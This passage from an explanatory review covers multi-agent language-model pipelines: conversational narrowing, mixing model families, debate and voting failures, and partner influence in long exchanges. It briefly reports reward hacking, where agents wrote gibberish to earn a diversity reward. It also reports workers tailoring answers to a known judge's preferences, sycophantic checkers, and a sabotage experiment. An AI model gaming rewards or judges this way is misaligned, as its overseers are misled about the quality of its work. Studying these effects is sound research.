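Kong and colleagues also ran a single agent that read only its own output. For all four models they tested, its within-run diversity did not differ significantly from that of three copies. Adding copies mostly added vocabulary. The pattern can therefore appear without agents flattering each other. But someone who blames shared habits could argue that a model reading its own output is the purest case of them. The cause could be the closed loop or shared habits, since the result is consistent with either, and only tests on groups of different models can distinguish the two.

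### Thirteen attempts to widen the range

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to the randomness of word choice, the length of replies, the prompts, the memory, the number of agents and the surrounding software. In one prompt, they told agents to treat everything in memory as a blacklist. In another, they gave agents the biographies of well-known scholars. Counting each model separately, they made 73 comparisons with the standard set-up.

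After correction for multiple comparisons, the only change that significantly raised either measure of diversity was a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen-7B for moving away from earlier meanings. The agents earned the reward by writing gibberish. In one run they endlessly repeated variants of "next step" in Chinese and English, mixed with scraps of code. Cross-run diversity fell significantly in about 30 of the 73 comparisons, so many of the attempted remedies made separate runs more alike.

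Some of these failures help identify the cause. Kong and colleagues cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's bias toward agreeing by 58% by adjusting its internal activity, but its diversity did not improve. Two models that hobbyists had modified to remove safety restrictions behaved much like the standard ones. Politeness and safety training are therefore unlikely to fully explain narrowing. This conclusion may not apply to the nightly celebrations in Project Vend, because a conversation can narrow without the participants praising each other.

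Another result fits the proposed mechanism badly. When Kong and colleagues switched off GPT-4-mini's long-term memory, cross-run diversity fell by 0.18. It should have risen, because the agents had less of the history to read. They could still read the most recent rounds, which may be enough to keep the loop going. Even so, the simple explanation that accumulating old text crowds out new ideas needs some amendment.

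Kong and colleagues did only three runs per condition, so they could also have missed useful remedies. Moving Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to a different agent framework raised its within-run diversity by 0.20, one of the largest changes they recorded, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Their results give no reason to expect an easy fix for an idle loop, but they don't rule one out.

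### A group drawn from three model families

The most relevant of the 13 changes replaced three copies of the same model with three agents, one each running GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft respectively. The prompts, memory and other settings stayed the same. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Kong and colleagues compare the mixed group's diversity late in its runs with that of groups made up of copies of each model.

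| Group | Late-stage diversity | Mixed group minus this group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4 | 0.405 | −0.156 (−0.202 to −0.113) |
| Three copies of GPT-4-mini | 0.346 | −0.097 (−0.165 to −0.034) |
| One of each | 0.249 | |
| Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 | 0.030 (−0.026 to 0.074) |

The mixed group's variety score fell within the range of the single-model groups, so whether mixing helped depends on which single-model group it replaced. A developer who swapped two of three Phi-4 copies for the other models would have lost variety, while one who did the same with DeepSeek-V3 would have gained little or none. The mixed group also scored below 0.323, the average of the three single-model groups.

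Kong and colleagues don't specify which measure these scores use, but the size of the scores suggests they measure cross-run diversity. If so, separate conversations among mixed models ended up more alike than separate conversations among copies of Phi-4. In the paper's regressions, mixing also lowered cross-run diversity, by 0.086 compared with the pooled standard runs. Within-run diversity fell by only 0.011, which could easily be chance.

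This is the best direct evidence that mixing model families does not keep an idle conversation from drifting, but it comes from three runs of 200 rounds with one combination of models. That combination excluded the strongest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Kong and colleagues treat the regression as exploratory because it pools different models in the baseline. Another trio could well fall elsewhere in the range, or outside it.

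The loop may explain why conversations narrow, while the models still largely determine what they narrow to. Kong and colleagues tested four model families for a shift from making statements toward asking questions and found it in all four, as one would expect if most models amplify some of the same tendencies. On other scales, such as individualism versus collectivism, the families moved in different directions or barely moved, and each model's text remained easy to identify even after 1,000 rounds.

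### Other chains of different models

Loops made of different models can also fail more crudely, by falling into repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral's Mistral Nemo to Meta's Llama 2 13B. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They held 50 conversations, each starting from a different opening sentence and lasting 25 turns per model. Each model received only the other's latest output. In 35 of the conversations, the models began repeating themselves. One conversation started with train stations at night and reached a list of places the writer likes to go: the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library. After one model produced such a phrase, the other usually copied it instead of changing the subject.

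So separate training by different developers did not keep this pair from repeating themselves. But base models tend to do that anyway, and Maiti and colleagues cut every output off at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), often in mid-sentence. They also didn't pair either model with a copy of itself. If two copies of Llama 2 had repeated themselves in 45 of 50 conversations, the mixed pair's 35 would look like a benefit of mixing.

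A loop of repeated paraphrasing settles into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection". The cycle persisted when four models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba took turns paraphrasing. Successive versions also became easier for Llama3-8B to predict, even when other models had written them, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models share the attractor.

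This result shows that different models can sustain the same loop. But a paraphrase has to keep the original's meaning, so the task itself limits how much the text can vary. An exchange in which agents can change the subject can develop in far more ways.

Losing facts matters more in a pipeline than losing variety, and the choice of model clearly affects the loss of facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated news articles from English into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on a road became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after an accident and an explosion. The researchers measured how quickly facts disappeared when Llama-3.1-8B did all the translating, when Mistral-7B did, and when each step used one of the two at random.

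| Chain | Change in factual score per round trip, via French | Via Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama only | −0.004 | −0.018 |
| Mistral only | −0.007 | −0.038 |
| Mixed | −0.007 | −0.035 |

When translating through Thai, the mixed chain lost facts a little more slowly than Mistral alone and almost twice as fast as Llama alone. When translating through French, Mohamed and colleagues judged it slightly worse than either model alone, although it equals Mistral in the rounded figures. When rephrasing in English, the mixed chain did worse than either Llama or Mistral alone. Adding Google's Gemma made the rephrasing chain worse still, but adding it to a translation chain that used both French and Thai slightly slowed the loss. Mixing models did not reliably protect against loss, and through Thai the loss depended much more on whether the chain included Mistral, the weaker translator, than on whether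 it was mixed.

These results also count against the strongest version of the closed-loop view. When Llama was set to almost always choose the most likely next word, factual accuracy declined slightly over the first two translations into French and back, then stabilized. Stricter instructions also preserved more of the original. A closed loop can run for 100 rounds and do fairly little damage if the task is easy and tightly constrained.

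Groups of different models also converge when they have real material to work on. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) gave groups of two, three or five models a comment written by a person and asked them to agree on a short label for its theme. The largest groups included models from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Google. With the most formal prompt, the average word overlap between the five models' final labels was 0.62 after one round of discussion and 0.71 after five. The models also sounded more confident as the rounds went on.

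The exercise was meant to produce agreement, so this convergence may have been useful. Parfenova and colleagues had no groups made up of copies of one model for comparison, and no answer key to show whether the labels improved. But the models converged even though they started from a human-written comment, so outside text that arrives only once, at the start, evidently does not prevent convergence.

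### From idle conversations to pipelines with outside information

The closed-loop view is well supported for narrowing in idle conversations, but less so for drift in pipelines, because hardly any of this evidence involves agents with separate jobs. Kong and colleagues gave their standard agents no goal to drift from. The closest they came was a prompt that assigned the roles of explorer, critic and keeper of alternatives in an open-ended brainstorm. This prompt significantly lowered cross-run diversity in three of the four models tested, but the brainstorm had no finished product and the agents received no test results.

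A loss of variety may also be harmless, and convergence helped the agents in El and colleagues' study with mathematics problems. If the planner, worker and checker in the login example narrow three theories down to one, the measured loss of variety could be the same whether that theory is right or wrong. Narrowing is dangerous when the agents discard a possibility they still need, and embedding distances can't show whether they have done so.

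The view predicts that in pipelines that receive outside information, the source of new text should matter more than the variety of models. Suppose a user's request is 300 words long and the agents write 500 words per message. After 20 messages, the request makes up about 3% of the text. If a 200-word test report arrives after every message, outside text makes up about 30%. Without test reports, a mixed-model pipeline should behave much like a same-model pipeline, and both should narrow more than a same-model pipeline with test reports.

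*The Devil Behind Moltbook*, a 2026 paper on closed societies of agents, describes a group that ended up repeating "Keep building" and argues that such a group can't recover its variety without outside intervention. The evidence is a case study, so it shows that the failure happens, but not how often it happens or how much outside input would prevent it.

The amount of outside text can't be the only thing that matters, however. Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated passages into GPT-4-mini's prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation shifted for a while and then returned to its narrow range. The passages had no bearing on what the agents were discussing, and the software didn't save them to memory, so the agents had little reason to build on them. A failed test, by contrast, contradicts something the agents have just written, and a pipeline can require them to deal with it before they continue.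 Experiments on outside checks and role design could test whether that works better than changing the model.

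## The case that mixing models brings failures of its own

Putting a different model in one role changes the habits that enter the conversation, how well that role does its job, and how well the other roles understand its messages. A developer who decides against mixing can use copies of the best available model in every role. Unless each model in a mixture is the best at its own role, mixing puts a worse model in at least one role, and the added variety has to make up for that.

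The case against mixing models is most persuasive when it adds that models of unequal ability work badly together. Stronger models lose votes to weaker ones, give in to them or compromise with them, and the weaker models also misread their instructions. On this view, a developer who mixes models to prevent drift may end up with a pipeline that is less accurate and harder to test.

### What a weaker model does to the others

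Suppose the login repair succeeds only if the planner, worker and checker all do their jobs, and the best model does each job properly 95% of the time. If failures are independent, a pipeline that uses the best model in all three roles succeeds about 86% of the time. Replacing the worker with a model that succeeds only 80% of the time lowers that to 72%. Even a capable checker can do damage by agreeing too readily. If the worker confidently defends its code against every complaint, the checker may withdraw its complaints, and the developer pays for a checker that doesn't stop any errors.

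*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether variety among models makes up for lower quality. It studied a design in which several proposers answer the same request and an aggregator writes a final answer from their drafts. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the design, using a mixture of open models that scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

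Li and colleagues replaced the six different proposers in a two-layer version of that mixture with six drafts from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. A single WizardLM answer scored 53.1%, so the original mixture was six points better than one answer from its best model, and worse only when that model also supplied six drafts. Wang, Wang and colleagues had also tried a single proposer and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier test used a weaker model.

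But a Qwen model did the aggregating in both cases, so even the winning version was not a same-model pipeline. The comparison shows that mixing models within one role can be a mistake, but not that using different models for different roles is. Li and colleagues did vary the aggregator on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code. With six drafts from a DeepSeek coding model, accuracy was 50.8% when a general-purpose Qwen model combined them and 52.6% when the coding model combined them itself. The best mixture of proposers reached 47.0%.

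### Losing the vote, or giving in before it

When a pipeline decides by majority vote, weak models can overrule a strong one. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two others are right on 60%. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. If the two weak models always make the same errors, they decide every vote, and accuracy falls to 60%.

In *RAL2M*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe shared errors in panels of models that judge whether a stored answer fits a customer's question. They attribute these errors to overlapping training data and cite earlier studies in which simple voting barely improved on the strongest model.

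Discussion can make a group's answers worse, because an agent with the right answer may abandon it before the vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered a question, then twice read the others' answers and reasoning and revised its own answer. The table shows some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

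| Group | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Three Llama | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Three Mistral | 33.6% | 24.4% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on its own. Adding two Mistral agents and having the group debate lowered the score by nearly 24 points. Voting before the debate accounted for 17 of those points, so in this group being outvoted lowered the score more than being persuaded did.

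The agents did persuade one another, though. Across the experiments, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce these changes.

Groups of copies of one model had much the same trouble. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points in both the seven mixed groups and the three groups of copies. Wynn and colleagues present weak partners as the danger. Their figures do show that a strong model usually does better alone than with weak ones, but not that debate itself harms mixed groups more than copies.

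### Compromising with the expert

Teams can also waste expertise by compromising between expert and non-expert views. Suppose four agents rank items by their value for survival, and the expert ranks an item first while the other three rank it ninth. A team that averages the rankings puts the item seventh, even if it has identified the expert.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) observed roughly this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They had teams of four agents with no assigned roles discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five demanding benchmarks, with models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. These figures are relative, so if the best member would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, a team with a 41.1% shortfall would answer about 29.

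To find the cause, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which member was the expert. This helped only modestly in the survival exercises, so the teams' main problem was failing to defer to the expert, rather than failing to identify one. Team members often negotiated toward a middle position, and teams that compromised more tended to do worse. Larger teams also diluted the expert's contribution more. Human teams usually match their expert's performance in such exercises once they know who the expert is.

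Single-model teams also compromise. In the survival exercises, some teams were four copies of one model, with the expert's information in one copy's context, and Pappu and colleagues report the same difficulty for both kinds of team. But compromise probably does more harm in mixed teams. Copies that have been given the same material have much the same information, so averaging their views loses less expertise.

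### Misreading a partner's instructions

Different models may also interpret the same message differently. Suppose the checker writes, "Accepted. Consider handling empty passwords too." One worker might treat the second sentence as optional, while another might reopen the finished job and edit more files. A worker running the same model as the checker may be more likely to interpret the sentence as intended, since both learned their conventions from the same training.

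The closest experimental evidence is about differences in ability between models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared pairs of two strong models, two weak models, or one of each. The strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the weak ones had about one billion and three billion parameters.

| Pair | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) | Vehicle routing (CVRP) |
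|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Weak and weak | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Strong and weak | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |

Adding a strong partner made the results slightly worse on all three tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overload, in which the weak model receives a long chain of reasoning and skips or misinterprets parts of it. In their example, a rectangle is 8 cm long and its width is 3 cm less. A strong planner wrote a clear three-step plan, but the weak solver misread the step about the width and gave the area as 25 square centimetres instead of 40.

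Two weak models gave 64, which is even further from the right answer, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues present it as the better performance. The example therefore shows misreading, but it doesn't show that an equal partner helps. The weak models are also tiny by current standards, and two large recent models from different developers might interpret each other's output well enough to avoid the problem.

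### Training and testing a mixture

Training a pipeline's agents together can cause problems when the agents have separate weights. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to answer questions using a search engine. A verifier decided whether the evidence was sufficient, a search agent looked for more, and an answer agent wrote the reply. They started from GRPO, a standard training method that scores an attempt by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts, then uses that score to update every agent involved.

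If training normalizes all agents' rewards with one shared average and standard deviation, some agents' updates may be too large, which makes training unstable. Suppose rewards average 0.8 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, on the steps where the search agent acts. In the approximation that Feng, Zheng and colleagues derive, the mean squared size of the search agent's updates is then (0.5² + 0.3²)/0.4², or about 2.1 times what it would be if training used that agent's own average and standard deviation.

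In one experiment, all three agents started as Qwen2.5-7B but had separate weights during training. This led to a new failure, in which they learned to stop using the search agent. Their average accuracy across seven tests was 28.0%, compared with 41.5% when the three roles shared one set of weights. A small change to the training method, scoring each agent against its own average, fixed the failure and raised their accuracy to 43.8%.

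Testing is harder to fix because each added role multiplies the number of possible pipelines. With three models and three roles, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pipelines, and only three of them use the same model throughout. When a developer upgrades one of the three models, 19 of the 27 pipelines change, but only one of the three same-model pipelines does. With five models and four roles, there are 625 possible pipelines, and only five of them use the same model throughout.

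Nine well-chosen pipelines out of the 27 can test every pair of models in every pair of roles, but they could still miss a failure that requires three particular models. Testing each model with a copy of itself is no substitute for testing the mixtures, as the earlier praise-and-urgency example illustrated. The best mixture can also differ from task to task. Li and colleagues tried 13 of the 25 possible ways to mix six proposers from three models, and a different mixture came first on each of their three tests.

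Still, a developer who has a particular mixture in mind has less work to do than the figure of 27 would mean. They mainly need to compare the mixture with copies of its best model, and repeat the comparison when a model changes.

### Where mixtures have done better

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found much larger benefits from mixing. They built groups of 2 to 16 agents from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave the agents different personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. On a formal logic test, a mixed group of eight beat the best single-model group by 14.28 percentage points after four rounds of debate. The reported percentages fit a test of 126 questions, so the gap is 18 questions. With only two agents, the mixed group scored one question lower.

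The same groups of eight can also be compared without any debate.

| Eight agents with personas | Vote without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen copies | 50.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama copies | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Mistral copies | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Mixture of all three | 55.6% | 53.2% |

Without debate, the mixture was only 3.2 points ahead of the best group of copies. Across all group sizes, it ranged from 1.6 points behind to 4.0 points ahead. Most of the 14-point advantage arose because debate badly hurt the Qwen and Llama copies but hardly affected the mixture.

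This is some of the best evidence that copies can reinforce each other's errors and that pairing them with different models can limit the damage, but the pattern isn't consistent. The Mistral copies did slightly better with debate, and a mixture of 16 agents without personas scored 6.3 points lower with it.

Yang and colleagues also report that two varied agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. But the score for identical agents is an average over three models, and a developer would normally pick the best one. The two varied agents also had different personas. In the voting experiments, averaged over seven tests, the highest accuracy was 65.5% for identical agents, 66.0% with varied personas, 71.5% with varied models and 76.9% with both. Varying personas may therefore help more when the models also differ.

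Cost is another reason to mix models. Feng, Zheng and colleagues compared a search pipeline that used Qwen2.5-7B in all three roles with one that kept that model as the verifier but used Llama-3.2-3B for the search and answer agents. The two pipelines were almost equally accurate, and the mixed one cost 41.8% less and responded 31.6% faster. They assumed prices of $0.30 per million tokens for the larger model and $0.06 for the smaller one.

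For many developers, this is probably the strongest argument for mixing, and it doesn't depend on variety. But Feng, Zheng and colleagues had trained the agents to work together, and connecting the same two models without that training might not preserve the accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

Gaps in ability between models explain much of why mixing can hurt. If three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model that always make the same errors would stay at 80%. Mixing helps in that case, but it hurt in the earlier example, where one checker was right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%.

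Li and colleagues found that adding a slightly weaker model can lower accuracy. They combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, then added answers from a second model. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as good as Qwen2-7B on this test, raised accuracy by around two points. A DeepSeek coding model that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Mixing models of similar ability doesn't always help, however. In another test with one round of aggregation, accuracy was 70.7% with three drafts from Qwen and three from Llama, 69.0% with six from Qwen, and 71.3% with six from Llama. A developer who didn't know which model was better would have been fairly safe with the mixture, but one who knew would have done slightly better with Llama alone.

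Li and colleagues also report an average advantage of 3.8 points for a single model across general knowledge, code and mathematics, but only when the system uses the best specialist for each subject. A developer who assigns questions that way is already using several models, one for each kind of work. When the system didn't know which subject a question came from, the best mixture beat copies of the best all-round model by 0.35 points.

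The form of the answer also affects how easily weak models can outvote a stronger one. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number rather than a multiple-choice option, Mistral was right only 34% of the time in experiments by Wynn and colleagues. Yet a vote by one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents was right 90.2% of the time, close to GPT-4o-mini's 93.2% alone. Two wrong numbers presumably match less often than two wrong choices among four options, so the Mistral agents seldom agreed on the same wrong answer.

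How the agents in a pipeline divide the work may matter even more. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarizes evidence that teams tend to help with work that splits into separate parts and can do worse when each step depends closely on the last. The steps in a planner, worker and checker pipeline often depend on each other in this way. Agents that answer the same exam question separately are much closer to doing independent work, so a benefit from voting may not carry over to a pipeline with handovers.

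It also matters which role gets the weaker model. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues had a weak model carry out a strong model's plan, accuracy fell. Feng, Zheng and colleagues maintained accuracy by keeping the stronger model in the role that decided whether the evidence was good enough. Their pipeline also had joint training and a search engine, so the placement of the models can't fully explain the result.

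Yang and colleagues' theory helps explain why getting varied answers is a separate problem from using them well. They count the independent lines of evidence in a group's answers, which they call effective channels. Four agents that solve a problem with the same algebra supply roughly one channel, while agents that use algebra, geometry and numerical estimates supply more. If each channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece of evidence, K channels leave at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty on average. With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% and four leave at most about 24%.

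In this calculation, adding a channel never reduces the information that the answers contain, but the calculation does not cover how well the group uses that information. A mixture may contain a correct argument that a single model would never have produced, then lose it through a vote, a compromise or a persuasive mistake. Yang and colleagues' theory is therefore compatible with the failures that Pappu and colleagues observed.

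### Whether models recognize their partners

Some failures of mixing might shrink if a model could identify the kind of model it was working with. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by showing a model a single answer from another model and asking it to choose the other model's family from a list. The models came from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families.

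Models recognized their own family best, many of them with over 90% accuracy. They were much worse at recognizing other families, although GPT was somewhat easier to identify, perhaps because so much GPT-written text had entered other models' training data. Accuracy averaged 33.8% for text by models released before the identifying model's knowledge cutoff and 14.9% for text by later models. Random guessing among the five families would give 20%.

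A model's high accuracy on its own family's answers may overstate how well it recognizes them, because a model that always named its own family would score 100%. Choi and colleagues also report F1 scores, which penalize a model for wrongly attributing other models' answers to its own family. On mathematics, the GPT models' F1 score for recognizing GPT was 0.37. If they correctly identified 90% of GPT's answers, only about 23% of the answers they attributed to GPT would really have come from it, which is little better than chance.

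In another experiment, Choi and colleagues had one model, the sender, explain a mathematics problem to another, the solver. The sender's prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent". Naming the solver raised weaker solvers' accuracy by up to 10%, and senders gave them more structured explanations, for example with bullet points. Stronger solvers hardly benefited, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well whether or not the solver was named. The gains were more noticeable when senders wrote for copies of themselves or closely related models, which fits the idea that related models interpret each other's conventions better.

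Naming the worker in the planner's prompt is therefore easy to try when the worker in a mixed pipeline misreads instructions. It will probably help less if the worker is a very new model, because the planner's training data may contain nothing about it.

Telling a worker model which model will check its work is riskier than withholding the name. Choi and colleagues had models answer questions with and without being told which model would judge the answers, and found that some tailored their answers to a known judge's preferences. A worker could learn to match the checker's preferences without improving the work. Hiding the checker's name is an easy precaution, but it may help less in a same-model pipeline, where the worker's own preferences are already a good guide to the checker's.

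### Lower accuracy and drift

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which can fall without any drift, such as when an agent carelessly drops an instruction in one handover. Accuracy can also hold up for a while after drift begins. In the login example, the fix might pass every test while the clean-up keeps spreading to other files.

The debates come closest to measuring drift, because they involve repeated exchanges. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, accuracy often fell from one round to the next, and agents that kept a right answer in the first round were less able to resist disagreement in the second. But there were only two rounds of revision, and a multiple-choice question leaves little room for escalation, because once all three agents have settled on the same wrong option, they can't move further from the right one.

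The compromising that makes a team less accurate might also limit drift. Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage its team and found that the team's performance barely fell, apparently because compromising weakened the saboteur's influence as well as the expert's. A mixed team that averages its members' views could therefore be less accurate than its best member but harder for one extreme member to sway.

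## Whether a different partner changes where a long exchange ends

Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself usually turned to spiritual talk, but Anthropic did not repeat them with another company's model replacing one copy of Claude. Ko and Geiping compared same-model and mixed-model debates using seven models, most of them among their developers' smaller and cheaper ones.

### Debates with a copy and with another model

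Ko and Geiping chose 20 contested topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, and had two agents discuss each one for 20 turns, starting from the same neutral remark. They told one agent that it believed the arguments in favor and the other that it believed the arguments against. They ran these debates in both self-play and mixed-play. The agents received no outside input after the start, so these were closed loops, but each agent had a subject and a side to defend.

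The researchers compared the endings by turning each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that gives the message a position in a 384-dimensional space. Messages about zoos would lie far from messages about corporate tax, so the researchers subtracted the average of all messages on a topic from each message on that topic. In two dimensions, if the average message about zoos were at (4, 1) and a particular message at (5, 3), they would record that message as (1, 2). The result reflects how a model writes and argues more than what the debate was about. A model's endpoint is the position of its last message.

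In self-play, the debates started close together and moved apart over the 20 turns, each model's into a separate region. Copies of Nvidia's Nemotron, discussing violent video games, went from claims of scientific precision to slogans such as "You've just handed me the only sentence that matters". Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, discussing phones in schools, ended up rewording one bland template about responsible citizenship.

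The conversations still separated by model when Ko and Geiping dropped the opposing roles and called both agents "discussants", so these regions were not a by-product of the roles. They also repeated some debates with three random seeds, which vary the random part of word choice, and each debate ended in similar places every time. A different embedding model gave much the same overall picture.

The separation between the regions is harder to judge. Ko and Geiping score each model's separation by dividing the average squared distance between its endpoints and its nearest rival's by the spread of its own endpoints. All eight models they tested in self-play scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash, and the researchers take this as a sign of separation. But the formula can't produce a score below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score about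 2. For four of the eight models, the nearest rival's endpoints were on average closer to the center of the model's region than the model's own endpoints were.

A more convincing test, which shuffled the model labels at random, found that endpoints group by model more than chance would produce, but only weakly (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). The score for grouping by topic was slightly negative. Each model therefore has a typical region where its exchanges end, but these regions are broad and some lie close together.

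### Measuring who moves toward whom

Suppose a single number could describe a final message. In self-play, model A ends at 0 and model B at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 5.

Partnerward pull is how far a model moves toward its partner's self-play endpoint, as a share of the distance between the two models' self-play endpoints. A has moved 3 of the 10 units, so its pull is 0.3, and B has moved 5, so its pull is 0.5. A's dominance is B's pull minus A's, or 0.2, which means that B moved further toward A than A moved toward B. Contraction is the percentage by which the gap between the two shrinks. The gap fell from 10 units to 2, so contraction is 80%.

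With 384 numbers instead of one, the calculation needs vectors. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints on some topic, let m_A and m_B be the endpoints when the models debate each other, and let v = s_B − s_A be the line from A's self-play endpoint to B's. Then:

- A's pull is (m_A − s_A)·v / |v|²
- contraction is 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|
- A's movement off the line is |(m_A − s_A) − pull × v| / |v|

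Two models can each move toward the other's usual ending without getting much closer to each other, if one of them also moves off the line. In the example, suppose a second number also describes each message and is 0 at both self-play endpoints. A now ends at (3, 8) and B at (5, 0). The pulls are still 0.3 and 0.5, but A has moved off the line by 0.8 of the original distance. The two models are now about 8.2 units apart, so contraction is about 18% instead of 80%.

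### How far the models moved

Mean contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6%, so debating a different model brought the two endpoints somewhat closer together but usually left most of the distance between them. Contraction varied widely across pairings, as this selection shows.

| Pair, dominant model first | Dominance | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 32.2% |
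| Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash | 0.48 | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 0.36 | 68.0% |
| Gemini Flash and Grok 4.1 | 0.33 | −1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 0.25 | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | 26.9% |

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266. Its partners generally moved toward it more than it moved toward them, except for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. One pairing, Qwen with xAI's Grok, appears twice among the 17, once in each order. Both times, Grok moved toward Qwen more than Qwen moved toward Grok, by 0.26 and 0.23, so the result was repeatable for that pairing.

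GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with a pull of 0.665. Ko and Geiping describe it as especially malleable, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. This was the only pairing of two models from the same developer, and it had the largest contraction. Related models may adapt to each other more easily, or GPT-4.1 nano might have moved just as readily toward any partner.

Movement off the line averaged 0.817 of the distance between the self-play endpoints. This is weak evidence that mixed pairs have a kind of conversation that neither model has with a copy of itself, because a model's self-play endpoints also vary from topic to topic. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with one of the same model's self-play endpoints from another topic, the average was still 0.752. Only the remaining 0.065 might be due to the partner. This remainder was largest for Gemini Flash,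 at 0.190, and close to zero for Claude Haiku, Grok and Nemotron.

The pull needs a similar correction, because ordinary variation can produce a pull without any influence. Suppose B's self-play endpoint is (10, 0), and A's self-play debate happens to end at (0, 3). If A debated its own copy again and the debate ended at (0, −3), the formula would give a pull of about 0.17, although B was not involved. When endpoints vary in many directions, this effect is positive on average, and it is larger for models whose endpoints vary more. Some of the pull in Ko and Geiping's figures probably comes from this variation.

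This objection doesn't explain Claude Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash. Claude's self-play endpoints vary about four times as much as Gemini's, so ordinary variation would make Claude appear to give way more, but Gemini did. Gemini's dominance over Grok is much more doubtful, because Grok's endpoints also vary about four times as much as Gemini's and the two models ended no closer together than in self-play. Contraction is safer evidence that partners influence each other, since random variation doesn't tend to bring two models together.

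The results also depend on how the endpoints are averaged. The researchers rightly prefer to compare the models topic by topic. If they had averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring distances, contraction would have been 44.0%, and a different model would have been dominant in 7 of the 17 pairings, so the ranking of dominant models is not settled.

### What partners passed on

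A developer can't tell from the distances between embeddings whether an ending is good or bad. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself. They then compared how a model behaved with a given partner and with its own copy. The table shows how much each model's partners changed on average. Agreement runs from −1 to 1, and the other two scales from 0 to 1.

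| Model | Partners' flattery | Partners' comments about the conversation | Partners' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.116 | +0.021 | +0.039 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.097 | +0.003 | −0.109 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.080 | −0.002 | +0.060 |
| Nemotron | −0.020 | +0.035 | +0.167 |
| Claude Haiku | −0.040 | +0.151 | −0.076 |
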